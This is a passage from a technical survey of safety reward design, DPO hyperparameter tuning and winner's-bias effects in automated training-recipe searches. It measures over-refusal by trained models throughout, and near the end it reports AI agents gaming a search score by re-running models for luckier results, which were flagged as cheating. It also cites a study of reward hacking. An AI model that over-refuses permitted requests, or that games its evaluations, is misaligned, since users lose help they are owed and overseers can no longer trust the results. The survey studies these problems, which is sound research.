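where R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness, φ_i is the value of feature i and w_i is its weight. The reward model needs this correction because, on requests that the model should refuse, its scores for perfect refusals and for harmful answers overlapped almost completely.

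### The inner and outer loops

Fitting the weights requires responses of known quality. For each prompt, a model trained only to be helpful writes four responses to order, for example one perfect refusal, two refusals with different faults and one harmful answer. The rules determine their ranking, so nobody has to label them. The program then chooses the weights that minimise a hinge loss, averaged over all pairs of a better and a worse response to the same prompt:

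$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse})-R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better})\big)$$

A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better response scores at least 1 higher than the worse one. Suppose the reward model gives a good refusal 0.2 and a harmful answer 1.0. The refusal starts 0.8 behind, so the weighted features must add at least 1.8 more to its score than to the harmful answer's. If the grader gives "refuses" a probability of 0.95 for the refusal and 0.05 for the harmful answer, a weight of 2 on this feature is just enough, since 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. With a weight of 1, the refusal would lead by only 0.1 and the loss would be 0.9.

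This fitting is the inner loop. It takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are only about 20 weights and around 300 prompts per category are enough. In the outer loop, researchers use held-out comparisons to measure how often the reward ranks a flawed response above the ideal one. If the error rate is too high, they can add features or change the formula. Once it is low enough, they train the model with RL and test it, which is far slower. This split would suit an automated search, which could reject a bad reward before starting a training run.

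### What the fitted reward achieved

Mu and colleagues compared three large models. Researchers on the team labelled the results without knowing which model had written which response. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages.

| Training data and reward | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
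| Human safety data added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based reward added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based reward performed best because it caused much less over-refusal. The model trained with it was slightly less safe than the one trained on human data. The difference was similar on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, where 96.0% of its responses contained no disallowed content, compared with 99.8% for the human-data model. The model trained only for helpfulness reached 69.3% on those prompts, so its high F1 is weak evidence of safety. That F1 is probably high because most prompts in the human evaluation were harmless.

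The human data may also have been an unusually weak baseline. The first model trained on it refused every harmless prompt in the test set, because only a third of the harmless prompts in the data came with a refusal marked as bad. The team added more such refusals, but an over-refusal rate of 15% suggests some of the imbalance remained.

To see how much fitting the weights contributed, Mu and colleagues also set weights by hand on a smaller model. They gave the five classes of response evenly spaced values from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for disallowed content, with two middle classes sharing a value, and then tried the same values multiplied by ten.

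| Weights | F1 | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 93.1 | 2.9% |
| Set by hand, times ten | 92.9 | 67.5% |
| Fitted | 94.1 | 76.7% |

The differences in F1 are about as large as their standard errors, so fitting may not have improved the balance between safety and over-refusal, though it did improve the style of refusals. The weights also have to be large enough relative to the reward model's score, as the first row shows most clearly. The rules and the graders probably account for most of the success, and automatic fitting mainly avoids having to find the right scale by hand.

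### Choosing which rules apply

Mu and colleagues' features are fixed for each type of response. With a much larger set of rules, most would be irrelevant to any given prompt. RAMO, the reward model that Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, describe, uses five rules out of 100 for each pair of responses. Write ψ_i(A) for the score of response A under rule i. RAMO's selection picks the five rules with the largest total of

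$$|\psi_i(A)-\psi_i(B)|+\gamma\,\text{sim}(x,i)$$

The first part favours rules on which the two responses differ most. The second, weighted by γ, favours rules whose text is similar in meaning to the prompt x, so that a rule about sexual harassment isn't used to compare responses to a question about putting out a fire. Choosing the five rules this way requires scores on all 100, so the team trained a small model to predict which five to use. A larger model then scores both responses on those five rules, and the response with the higher average becomes the preferred one in the reward model's training data.

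### Weighting rules by their entropy

ENCORE, from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, sets the weights without any training. It relies on an observed pattern: rules whose scores are spread widely and evenly tend to agree less with human preferences. Across ten rules, the correlation between the entropy of a rule's scores and its accuracy was −0.96 on one dataset and −0.84 on another. ENCORE therefore gives rule k a weight of

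$$w_k=\frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

where H_k is the entropy of its scores and τ, normally 2, sets how strongly entropy counts. With two rules whose entropies are 1 and 2, the weights are 62% and 38%.

The pattern may not hold for every rule. A rule that correctly scores half of all responses 0 and the other half 1 has higher entropy than one that gives nearly every response the same score, but it is far more informative. A rule that gave every response the same score would have zero entropy and get the largest weight. It wouldn't change any ranking, but it would shrink the influence of the useful rules relative to a KL penalty. ENCORE describes constant scores as unlikely in practice.

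Both teams tested their reward models on the safety part of RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

| Reward model | Questions to refuse (Do Not Answer) | Harmless XSTest prompts | All five safety sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 rules | 81.6% | 95.6% | 93.9% |
| RAMO's five rules per pair | 91.2% | 93.2% | 95.1% |
| Ten rules, equal weights | 79.4% | 70.4% | 85.5% |
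| Ten rules, ENCORE weights | 91.9% | 72.4% | 88.5% |

Both methods raised the average mostly by improving on Do Not Answer, a set of 136 questions that accounts for about three quarters of ENCORE's gain. RAMO became worse at preferring helpful answers when the prompt was harmless. When the team used its rules to relabel 5,000 human comparisons, accuracy on harmless prompts was also lower, at 89.6% compared with 94.0% for the original human labels. A model trained with such a reward might well refuse too often.

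There is little evidence about the trained models themselves. RL with RAMO raised Llama 3.2 1B's score on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, from 54.2 to 56.8, and the 3B model's from 76.7 to 77.4. SafetyBench doesn't measure over-refusal. ENCORE didn't train a policy, and neither paper compared its weights with ones fitted by Mu and colleagues' method.

### Extracting rules from preferences

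People wrote the rules for Mu and colleagues' reward, but *AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) automates that step. Wang and Xiong gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, pairs of responses with the preferred one marked and asked it to justify the preference. The model then extracted general rules from its reasoning and merged the duplicates, which left 1 to 2% of the original number. During RL, a small verifier checks each response against every rule. The share of rules satisfied is multiplied by 10, reduced by 7.5, and added to the reward model's score. The rules are extracted automatically, but they all have equal weight, and Wang and Xiong set the scale by hand.

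The model trained with rules from just 256 examples had a length-adjusted win rate of 21.6% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, compared with 16.8% for the best baseline. Part of that gain may come from the verifier's instructions, under which a response gets credit only if it is also concise.

Nobody has shown that extracting rules from preferences works for safety. When Mu and colleagues' annotators ranked responses to users who mentioned self-harm, some favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline, which is no use to people in other countries. A system that extracts rules from such preferences would probably turn this mistake into a rule.

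### Weights that change during training

Some rewards are easier to learn than others, so weights that suit the start of training may be wrong by the end. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to adjust the weights during training.

Hypervolume-guided weighting tests the model after every step and measures how much the new checkpoint adds to the hypervolume of the Pareto frontier so far. The next step's rewards are then multiplied by

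$$0.5+1.5\tanh(\Delta\text{HV})$$

The multiplier is 0.5 when the checkpoint adds nothing and approaches 2 when it adds a lot. The multiplier scales the whole reward, so despite the method's name, it doesn't change the relative weights people chose for accuracy, brevity and clarity.

On maths problems with GRPO, the method improved all three measures when the weights favoured accuracy, raising accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0%, but accuracy fell slightly when the weights were equal. Standard GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels any multiplier that all responses in the group share. Unless another term in the training prevented this, the GRPO differences may be mostly noise.

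The other method does change the weights. It computes each objective's gradient, the direction in which training on that objective alone would move the model. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large or points the same way as the others. In the maths experiments, brevity quickly lost weight, most of which went to accuracy. With GRPO, the model's answers averaged 650 tokens instead of 831 or more, with no loss of accuracy.

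This method could give safety too little weight. With only two objectives, the agreement between their gradients adds the same amount to both, so weight moves towards the one with the larger gradient. Once a model refuses most of the attacks in training, the safety gradient may be small because failures are rare, and the method would then shift weight to helpfulness. A developer might want the opposite if the remaining failures are severe. Lu and colleagues didn't test refusals. Their closest test to safety asked models for database code that gives correct results and resists attack.

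### Safety rewards in 2026

Work from 2026 that was tested on safety has mostly automated the criteria, while people still set the weights. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that use tools. For each task, GPT-5.1 writes a checklist covering four areas: the choice of tools, the inputs to those tools, the final response and helpfulness. Programs check every item except whether the response is a refusal, which a judge model decides. The reward is a weighted average of the scores in the four areas. The team used an ablation study to choose separate fixed weights for harmful, sensitive and harmless tasks.

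On Qwen3-8B, RUBAS lowered average risk over four agent safety tests from 52.7% to 15.9%, compared with 24.2% for a simpler reward that checks only whether the agent refused and which tools it called. Accuracy at calling tools fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. On Qwen3-14B, the advantage over the simpler reward was under two points. GLM-4.7-Flash stopped calling tools properly when trained with the simpler reward, while RUBAS lowered its risk from 37.1% to 28.2%. A detailed reward therefore seems to make training more reliable, even where it doesn't make the model much safer.

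Other recent designs set the balance by hand. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) follows the style of Mu and colleagues' reward, but gives 1.5 points for a safe response to a harmful prompt and 0.5 points for a safe response to a sensitive prompt. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that an efficiency term in a reward borrowed from earlier work discouraged the model from asking clarifying questions in risky situations. In response, the team used a weighted sum in which the safety term dominates.

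*GD²PO* (2026) is an exception, because it handles conflicts between rewards during training. On both base models tested, its best variant achieved a higher combined score for helpfulness and harmlessness than the methods it was compared with. But weights may matter less than people expect. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) combined a main reward with an auxiliary one, and in its experiments changing the weights affected when the auxiliary reward took over but not the end result of training.

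### What a weighted sum can't reach

Adding scores together rules out some compromises, however well a program fits the weights. Suppose a user asks about a dangerous chemical, and the model can respond in three ways. The table shows each response's total reward for three weights on safety, with the rest of the weight on helpfulness.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Total, 30% safety | Total, 50% safety | Total, 70% safety | Product |
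|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Full instructions | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

All three responses are on the Pareto frontier, but no choice of weights gives the overview the highest total. This is because, on a graph, it lies below the straight line between the other two, where the frontier bends inwards. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) describes this as a fundamental disadvantage of weighted sums.

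A good objection to this argument is that language models choose their responses at random, so a model could refuse half the time and give full instructions the other half. Its average scores would be 0.6 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, better than the overview's. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that once such random policies are allowed, the set of achievable average scores is convex, so its frontier has no inward bends. In that sense the weighted sum misses nothing. But a model that gives dangerous instructions to half of the people who ask for them is clearly worse than one that always gives an overview, and the weighted sum still ranks it higher because the sum depends only on average scores.

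### Products, separate rewards and constraints

Multiplying the scores favours the overview, as the last column shows. Randomising no longer helps, since alternating between refusal and full instructions earns an average of 0.20. OpenAI used a product of this kind to train GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) score each response from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiply the two. A seriously unsafe response earns no reward, however helpful it is. A refusal can still earn a good reward if it gives a reason and suggests safe alternatives, which count as indirect help.

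In a controlled comparison with refusal training, the new method made the model safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. It also made responses more helpful. However, the method changed the SFT example responses as well as the reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much the product itself contributed.

A product has no explicit weights, but the scale of each score has a similar effect. If the safety score in the example were squared, the refusal would still score 0.20, but the overview would drop to 0.18, so the refusal would rank higher. Someone has to decide how steeply the safety score should fall as a response becomes more dangerous.

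AlphaAlign, one of ReSI's three training methods, avoids the conflict in another way. In the original version, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, describe, the reward depends on whether the prompt carries a "harmful" or "harmless" label:

- On a harmful prompt, the model earns points for refusing and for following the required format, which includes reasoning about safety before the answer.
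- On a harmless prompt, it loses points for refusing. If it answers, it earns a bonus for being more helpful than the average of its own attempts, and no penalty for being less helpful.

Helpfulness therefore never competes with refusal on a harmful prompt. In under 200 RL steps, the success rate of one adaptive attack on Qwen2.5 3B fell from 67.7% to 4.6%, and the share of harmless lookalikes handled correctly rose from 88.9% to 91.3%. On the 7B model, however, that share fell from 96.3% to 93.1%, and Llama 3.2 3B's score on school maths fell by 8.3 points. A bigger limitation is that a request like the one about the chemical has to be labelled either harmful or harmless, so the reward can't score a partial answer above both a refusal and full instructions.

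A constraint replaces the weight with a minimum. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests maximising helpfulness subject to a safety threshold t, which a developer can approximate with the reward

$$r_{\text{help}}-\lambda\max(0,\;t-r_{\text{safe}})$$

With t at 0.5 and λ at 5, the refusal earns 0.2, the overview 0.5 and the full instructions −0.5. A threshold is easier to discuss than a weight because it defines what is unacceptable, but it doesn't reward further gains in safety once the model has passed. ReSI's gate applies a similar idea to finished models, but it can only choose among the models that training has produced. If every training run uses a weighted sum, the compromise that the developer wants may not be among them.

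### The ranking behind the weights

Fitted weights reproduce whatever ranking they were fitted to. If somebody reversed the ranking in Mu and colleagues' data, the same program would fit weights that reward harmful answers, and the loss could be just as low.

The right ranking isn't obvious, even to a single developer. In Mu and colleagues' example policy, the model should refuse any request for advice on committing a crime. By 2025, OpenAI's policy instead depended on whether a response would make harm materially easier. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model may now give a broad overview when asked about car thieves' most effective strategies. Weights fitted to the older ranking would score a refusal above that overview, the reverse of weights fitted to the newer one, and the fitting error doesn't measure which policy is better.

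The ranking also leaves out how much worse one response is than another. The hinge loss requires the same lead of 1 whether the worse response is a slightly rude refusal or instructions for a crime. In RL, the sizes of these gaps determine which mistakes the model stops making first. A developer who thinks one harmful answer is as bad as 50 needless refusals has to put that judgement into the reward, for example by requiring a larger lead for some pairs.

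## Which training settings matter, and how much can tuning them gain?

Even a perfect search over settings can gain no more than the difference between the best recipe in the search space and the one the developer would have used anyway. Write S(ρ) for the true score of a recipe, R for the search space and ρ₀ for the developer's default:

$$\text{gain}\le\max_{\rho\in R}S(\rho)-S(\rho_0)$$

Papers report the gap between the best and worst settings more often than the gain over the default, which is usually smaller. If the scores in a grid run from 40 to 70 and the default scores 66, the gap is 30 points, but tuning can gain only 4. The measured gain may be larger than the true gain, because a search that keeps the best of many noisy runs tends to keep a lucky one.

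How much tuning helps therefore depends on how good the default settings are. The best evidence comes from DPO, where developers mainly tune two settings, the learning rate and β.

### What the learning rate and β do

For a pair of responses, let Δ measure how much more the model favours the better response y_w over the worse response y_l than the reference model does:

$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi(y_l|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

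In these terms, the DPO loss is

$$\ell=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the push that a pair gives to Δ at each update is proportional to

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The learning rate scales every update, and so does the first β in β σ(−βΔ). The β inside σ sets how far apart the two responses must be before the pair stops influencing training. The table shows the value of this expression for two values of β.

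| Δ | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.050 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.0048 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 0.0038 |

Training with β at 0.01 starts ten times more slowly than with β at 0.1, but it keeps changing the model long after the run at 0.1 has almost stopped. A lower β lets the model move further from the reference model if training goes on long enough, but in a short run it may keep the model closer to the reference.

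Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, showed this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with plain gradient descent. At the smallest values of β, the model barely moved. The KL divergence from the reference model peaked at 0.83 per token with β at 0.002, then fell to 0.54 with β at 0.01. A simple model predicts this shape. If training on a pair effectively stops once β σ(−βΔ) falls below some tolerance τ, the final margin is

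$$\Delta^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\Big)$$

When β is below 2τ, training never gets going. The margin is largest at about 4.6τ and shrinks again after that.

A search should therefore tune the two settings together. It also can't use the DPO loss to compare runs with different values of β, because the loss depends only on the product βΔ. Kruzhilov trained one model with β at 0.01 and another with β at 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but one model had moved about three times as far from the reference model as the other, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points.

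AdamW, a common optimiser that adjusts its steps to the size of recent gradients, partly offsets this effect, though the slowdown returns when β is very small. Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β, which keeps the same optimum and separates β's two roles. This makes tuning easier to understand, but he doesn't claim it beats ordinary DPO with a well-chosen learning rate.

### A grid of DPO runs

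In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained every model on Olmo 3's public preference data with the same nine combinations of learning rate (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). They then tried one to nine more combinations per model where better values seemed to lie outside this grid. Each run went through the data once, in about 2,000 updates.

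Four of the benchmarks test chat by having a judge model compare responses. Another seven test general skills, such as school maths, common sense and instruction following. None measures how often a model refuses harmful or harmless requests.

On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart. Elo is a rating scale from chess, and a gap of that size means the better model would win about 84.5% of comparisons. DPO improved on the SFT model by 176 points, a 73.3% win rate. The choice of settings thus made a bigger difference than the DPO stage, and the worst settings left the model worse than before DPO.

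But a competent developer would gain less than 295 points by tuning, because they would compare the DPO model with the SFT model and keep the better one. That would leave them at most about 176 points behind the best settings. A developer whose default settings already capture most of the benefit of DPO has even less to gain.

Settings matter less when DPO adds little to what the model has already learned. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, tuned the learning rate and β on GPT-2, a much smaller model, for the task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy stayed within about 0.2 points. The model had already trained on the correct labels with SFT, and the preference pairs repeated those labels.

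### How good is a borrowed default?

A developer's default usually comes from another model or dataset. Mahadik and colleagues measured the cost of this with normalised regret:

$$\text{regret}=\frac{\text{best}-\text{chosen}}{\text{best}-\text{worst}}$$

Regret is 0 for the best settings in the grid and 1 for the worst. If the chosen settings are the developer's default, regret is the largest possible gain from tuning, as a share of the spread. These are some of the results when they took the best of the nine shared combinations on one model and used it on another, scored by the average of all eleven benchmarks:

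| Settings chosen on | Used on | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.7B | 0.00 |
| 0.6B | 8B | 0.29 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 1.00 |
| 4B | 8B | 0.22 |
| 4B | 14B | 0.78 |

The combination that was best for both of the smallest models was almost the worst for the 4B model. Larger models generally did better with lower learning rates, but the trend was too irregular to be a reliable rule. The ranking of the combinations also differed between models of similar size from different families. Between Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, the rank correlation over the nine combinations was −0.67.

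Changing the data mattered just as much. When Mahadik and colleagues repeated the grid with UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, the settings chosen on the Olmo 3 data had a regret of 0 on the 0.6B model, 0.25 on the 1.7B and 0.67 on the 4B. On the 8B and 14B models, the best combination for each dataset was the worst for the other. Training length may be part of the reason, since the UltraFeedback runs had only 469 updates and a higher learning rate could have made up for the shorter run.

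A search that varies the data but not the training settings may reject a good mixture only because it needs a different learning rate. This may have happened with A3's random mixtures on Llama, where settings tuned for Qwen badly degraded the model.

These results come from one training run per combination, so chance may have decided the order of settings with similar scores. Chance is a less likely explanation for a combination that falls from first place to last on two models and in both directions.

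### What should the search measure?

Validation loss was a poor guide here, though it takes little compute to measure. When Mahadik and colleagues picked the combination with the lowest loss, the average regret was 0.50 on general skills and 0.62 on chat. On the smallest model, the lowest-loss combination was the worst one for chat.

Kruzhilov's result partly explains this, since the losses came from runs with different values of β. However, loss still didn't reliably predict benchmark scores among runs with the same β. The rank correlation between low loss and high scores was 0.67 on the largest model and −0.67 on the smallest.

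The best settings also depended on the model's purpose. The 8B model did best on chat with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ and best on general skills with a rate ten times higher. Rankings of the settings were fairly consistent across the four chat tests, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.84, but hardly consistent across the tests of general skills. Refusals may well need different settings again, since chat and general skills do.

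### Shorter runs and better searches

Developers can tune settings on the actual model and data without finishing every training run. After 600 updates, about 30% of a run, the ranking of settings correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on the model. On the 4B model, the combination leading at that point also finished with the best score. A developer who trained nine combinations to 30% and finished only the leader would use the compute of 3.4 full runs instead of nine.

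Stopping earlier is riskier. On the 1.7B model with UltraFeedback, the correlation for chat was 0.08 after 20% of training and 0.72 after 30%. Mahadik and colleagues therefore recommend using short runs to narrow the list of candidates rather than stopping at a fixed point. These runs contain only DPO, so they don't address the difficulty Chwa and colleagues found in judging a recipe halfway through SFT when RL comes next.

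Mahadik and colleagues also compared random search with four adaptive methods, including TPE and BOHB. To avoid thousands of new runs, they fitted four statistical models to their existing results and simulated the searches on them. With enough compute for about 16 full runs, random search found settings whose chat scores were on average about one standard deviation above the mean of the grid. The best adaptive method added between 0.09 and 0.16.

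CQR, which predicts a range of likely scores for each untested setting, was the most consistent method. The adaptive methods helped most on the 8B and 14B models and hardly at all on the 1.7B model. With compute for only two full runs, no method did detectably better than random search, because the compute ran out before the adaptive methods could learn anything.

Random search achieved most of the gain, as it did in Chwa and colleagues' comparison, so a developer tuning two settings can probably do well with a small random search and short runs.

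### Do settings affect refusals as much?

There seems to be no comparable grid for refusal and over-refusal. Smaller experiments suggest that the learning rate matters there too.

The clearest numbers are old and concern losing safety rather than gaining it. The 2023 paper *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* reports how often Llama 2 7B Chat gave highly harmful responses after being fine-tuned on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. The rate was 0.3% before this fine-tuning.

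| Batch size | Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 23.6% | 46.4% |
| 32 | 20.6% | 37.9% |
| 64 | 15.8% | 31.5% |
| 128 | 16.1% | 34.2% |

The higher learning rate roughly doubled the damage at every batch size. Increasing the batch size helped less than lowering the learning rate, and the benefit stopped at 64. But even the least damaging settings raised the rate from almost zero to nearly 16%, so tuning alone didn't protect the model.

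*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) tried a few versions of safety SFT with different learning rates, different harmful prompts and twice as many passes over the data. The balance between safety and refusals depended more on the learning rate than on the prompts or the extra passes. A poor result may therefore come from the learning rate rather than the data, although a handful of runs can't establish which matters more in general.

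*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) varied β when using DPO to train a small add-on that makes a model less toxic. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 halved the toxicity score, from about 0.24 to 0.12, but made the text less fluent, with perplexity rising from 10.8 to 13.2. Raising it to 0.7 hardly reduced toxicity further and made the text even less fluent. If β only held the model near its reference, a higher value should have changed the model less. Kruzhilov argues that β also speeds up learning, which would make more sense of the result, but the experiment didn't test this.

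In this case, tuning β mostly traded safety against fluency. A minimum fluency requirement would therefore limit the gain from tuning more than the choice of search method would.

### How much of a difference is chance?

Two training runs that use the same recipe but different random seeds produce slightly different models, usually because the seed changes the order of the examples. A gain from tuning is convincing only if it is clearly larger than the difference in scores between such runs.

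Several studies have measured it for safety:

- *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.5 points in attack success over three seeds.
- *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found standard deviations of 1.3 and 1.6 points in over-refusal on a hard test where the models refused about half of the harmless requests.
- In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the harmfulness score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was either 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

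A difference of two or three points between two settings, each trained once, is very weak evidence that one is better. Large differences are much more reliable. *DACE* (2026) repeated two safety training methods with three seeds each on Qwen2.5 7B. The differences in core safety scores were at least ten times the variation between seeds, but the differences in how often the models answered harmless requests were small enough to be noise. A search may therefore correctly identify a much safer recipe, but when it compares similar recipes on over-refusal, its choice may be almost random.

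The seed also has a sizable effect compared with choices made before post-training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took base models from 75 pretraining runs and gave each the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. Under this identical recipe, 49% of the variation in how often jailbreaks worked came from the pretraining data, 32% from the pretraining run and 19% from the post-training seed. The models have 1 billion parameters, and the estimates are rough.

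### Settings or the training objective?

The bound at the start applies within one search space. If all the recipes in it are mediocre, a developer gains more by adding a new kind of recipe than by tuning the existing ones.

Changing the data can reduce over-refusal even when the training settings stay fixed. *Safety for Whom?* replaced example answers from another source with the target model's own checked answers, and over-refusal fell from 15.2% to 5.2% in one comparison and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another.

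More data of the same kind seems to help less. Chen and colleagues compared training set size with score for 1,449 of their agents' methods. In seven of the ten failures, the two were almost unrelated. The better methods also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that adding data to a given method is useless.

Changing the objective can have a large effect too. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) trained a model to refuse harmful requests in Hausa. After SFT alone, the model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding DPO cut this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt. But *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports that three attempts at DPO, with different preference data, all failed to make the model refuse.

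Chen and colleagues tested the role of the objective more directly. They repeated their sycophancy search on Qwen3.5 2B, each time limiting what the agents could change. Two searches allowed only SFT, one with public data copied word for word and the other with any data the agents could build under the usual rules. A third allowed both SFT and KL self-distillation, again with free choice of data.

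| What the agents could use | Headroom closed | Feedback benchmark | ELEPHANT benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, free choice of data | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| SFT, public data only | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| SFT with KL self-distillation, free choice of data | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| No restriction | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

Each search tried at least 150 methods. The agents could tune the learning rate and other settings in all of them, yet with SFT alone they never got past 6%. The search with SFT and free data tried the most methods and still came last.

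### What the new mechanisms add

KL self-distillation uses the same measure of distance as a KL penalty, but its purpose is to make the model behave under pressure as it would without pressure. An entry that one of the agents added to the shared survey describes these steps:

1. Freeze a copy of the original model as the teacher.
2. Write two versions of each prompt, a neutral one and one in which, for example, the user insists on a wrong answer.
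3. Have the model in training respond to the version with pressure.
4. At each token of that response, compare its probabilities for the next token with those of the teacher, which sees the neutral version.
5. Train the model to reduce the KL divergence between the two.

The recipe also includes some neutral prompts for both models, to protect general ability.

SFT can use the same pairs of prompts, but it gives the model only one correct token at each position, while self-distillation gives it the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. In the version described here, the model also trains on its own responses, including the places where it starts to give in.

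The unrestricted agents also improved the teacher. About 74% of their methods edited internal activations, typically to make the teacher less sycophantic. The winning recipe combined a teacher edited this way with self-distillation.

The headline figures exaggerate the difference between the objectives because they are geometric means, which one low score reduces more than it would an ordinary average. The score on the third benchmark, inferred from the totals, is about 2% for SFT with free data and about 8% for both self-distillation and the unrestricted recipe. Ordinary averages across the three benchmarks would be about 13% for SFT, 28% for self-distillation and 36% for the unrestricted recipe. The order is the same, but the unrestricted recipe's average is less than three times that of SFT, instead of almost six times.

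The experiment also has only one run per condition. Repeated sycophancy searches vary enough that the eight-point advantage of the unrestricted search over self-distillation could be chance. The 14-point gain from adding self-distillation is less likely to be chance, but it still needs to be replicated. Chen and colleagues didn't run the held-out test or a Petri audit on these recipes, so it's unknown whether the better objectives also generalise better.

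SFT may also be a poor fit for sycophancy. The winning deception recipe used only SFT to train a model to give its neutral answer under pressure, and it did very well on its benchmarks, so the idea behind self-distillation may matter more than the KL term. A search that included both the SFT and KL versions for every failure could test this, but it would leave fewer trials for tuning each one.

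## What goes wrong when a model or classifier scores the search?

Every search so far keeps the recipe with the highest score, but a score can rise without the model becoming safer. This is the Goodhart effect: a measure becomes a worse guide once somebody optimises it. In a recipe search it can happen in three ways:

- Scores are noisy, and the best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one.
- The grader misreads certain responses, and the search drifts towards recipes that produce them.
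- The same grader shapes both the training and the final test, so the test repeats the mistake instead of exposing it.

### The best of 150 equal recipes

Suppose a search tries 150 recipes that are all equally good. Each trained model would pass 50% of all possible test items, and the search scores it on 200 of them, about the average size of the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used. Chance alone gives each score a standard error of

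$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{200}}\approx3.5\text{ points}$$

The highest of 150 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.65 standard errors above the mean. The winner therefore scores about 59%, 9 points above its true rate of 50%. If the untrained model also passes 50%, chance alone would appear to close 19% of the headroom.

The table shows the average overstatement, in points, for other numbers of recipes and items.

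| Equal recipes tried | 200 items each | 800 items each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 150 | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 5.7 |

Quadrupling the number of items halves the overstatement, while trying a hundred times as many recipes only about doubles it. Combining several benchmarks also reduces it, because a recipe then has to score well by chance on all of them at once.

A recipe can also pass a gate by luck. The winner of the search on Qwen2.5-72B passed the over-refusal gate by 0.001 on a scale from 1 to 10. An agent may even try to get lucky on purpose. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of their agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. Most of the 39 were re-runs of the same model in the hope of a higher score, and none became a reported result.

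### Shared items and fresh items

The overstatement is 9 points if the recipes' errors are independent. But most searches test every recipe on the same items, so the errors are partly shared. If the items happen to be easy, all 150 scores rise together, which doesn't favor any one recipe. When the errors of any two recipes have a correlation of r, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − r). It falls from 9.4 points to 6.6 at a correlation of 0.5, and to 3.0 at 0.9. The shared error remains, but it is as likely to lower all the scores as to raise them.

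*Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) compares two ways of using a budget of 64 MMLU-Pro questions to test eight configurations for running one 7-billion-parameter model. When each configuration got eight questions of its own, the best score was on average 18.9 points above the true score of the best configuration. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, it was 3.1 points above. Part of that drop came from giving each configuration eight times as many questions, which by itself makes the errors about 2.8 times smaller.

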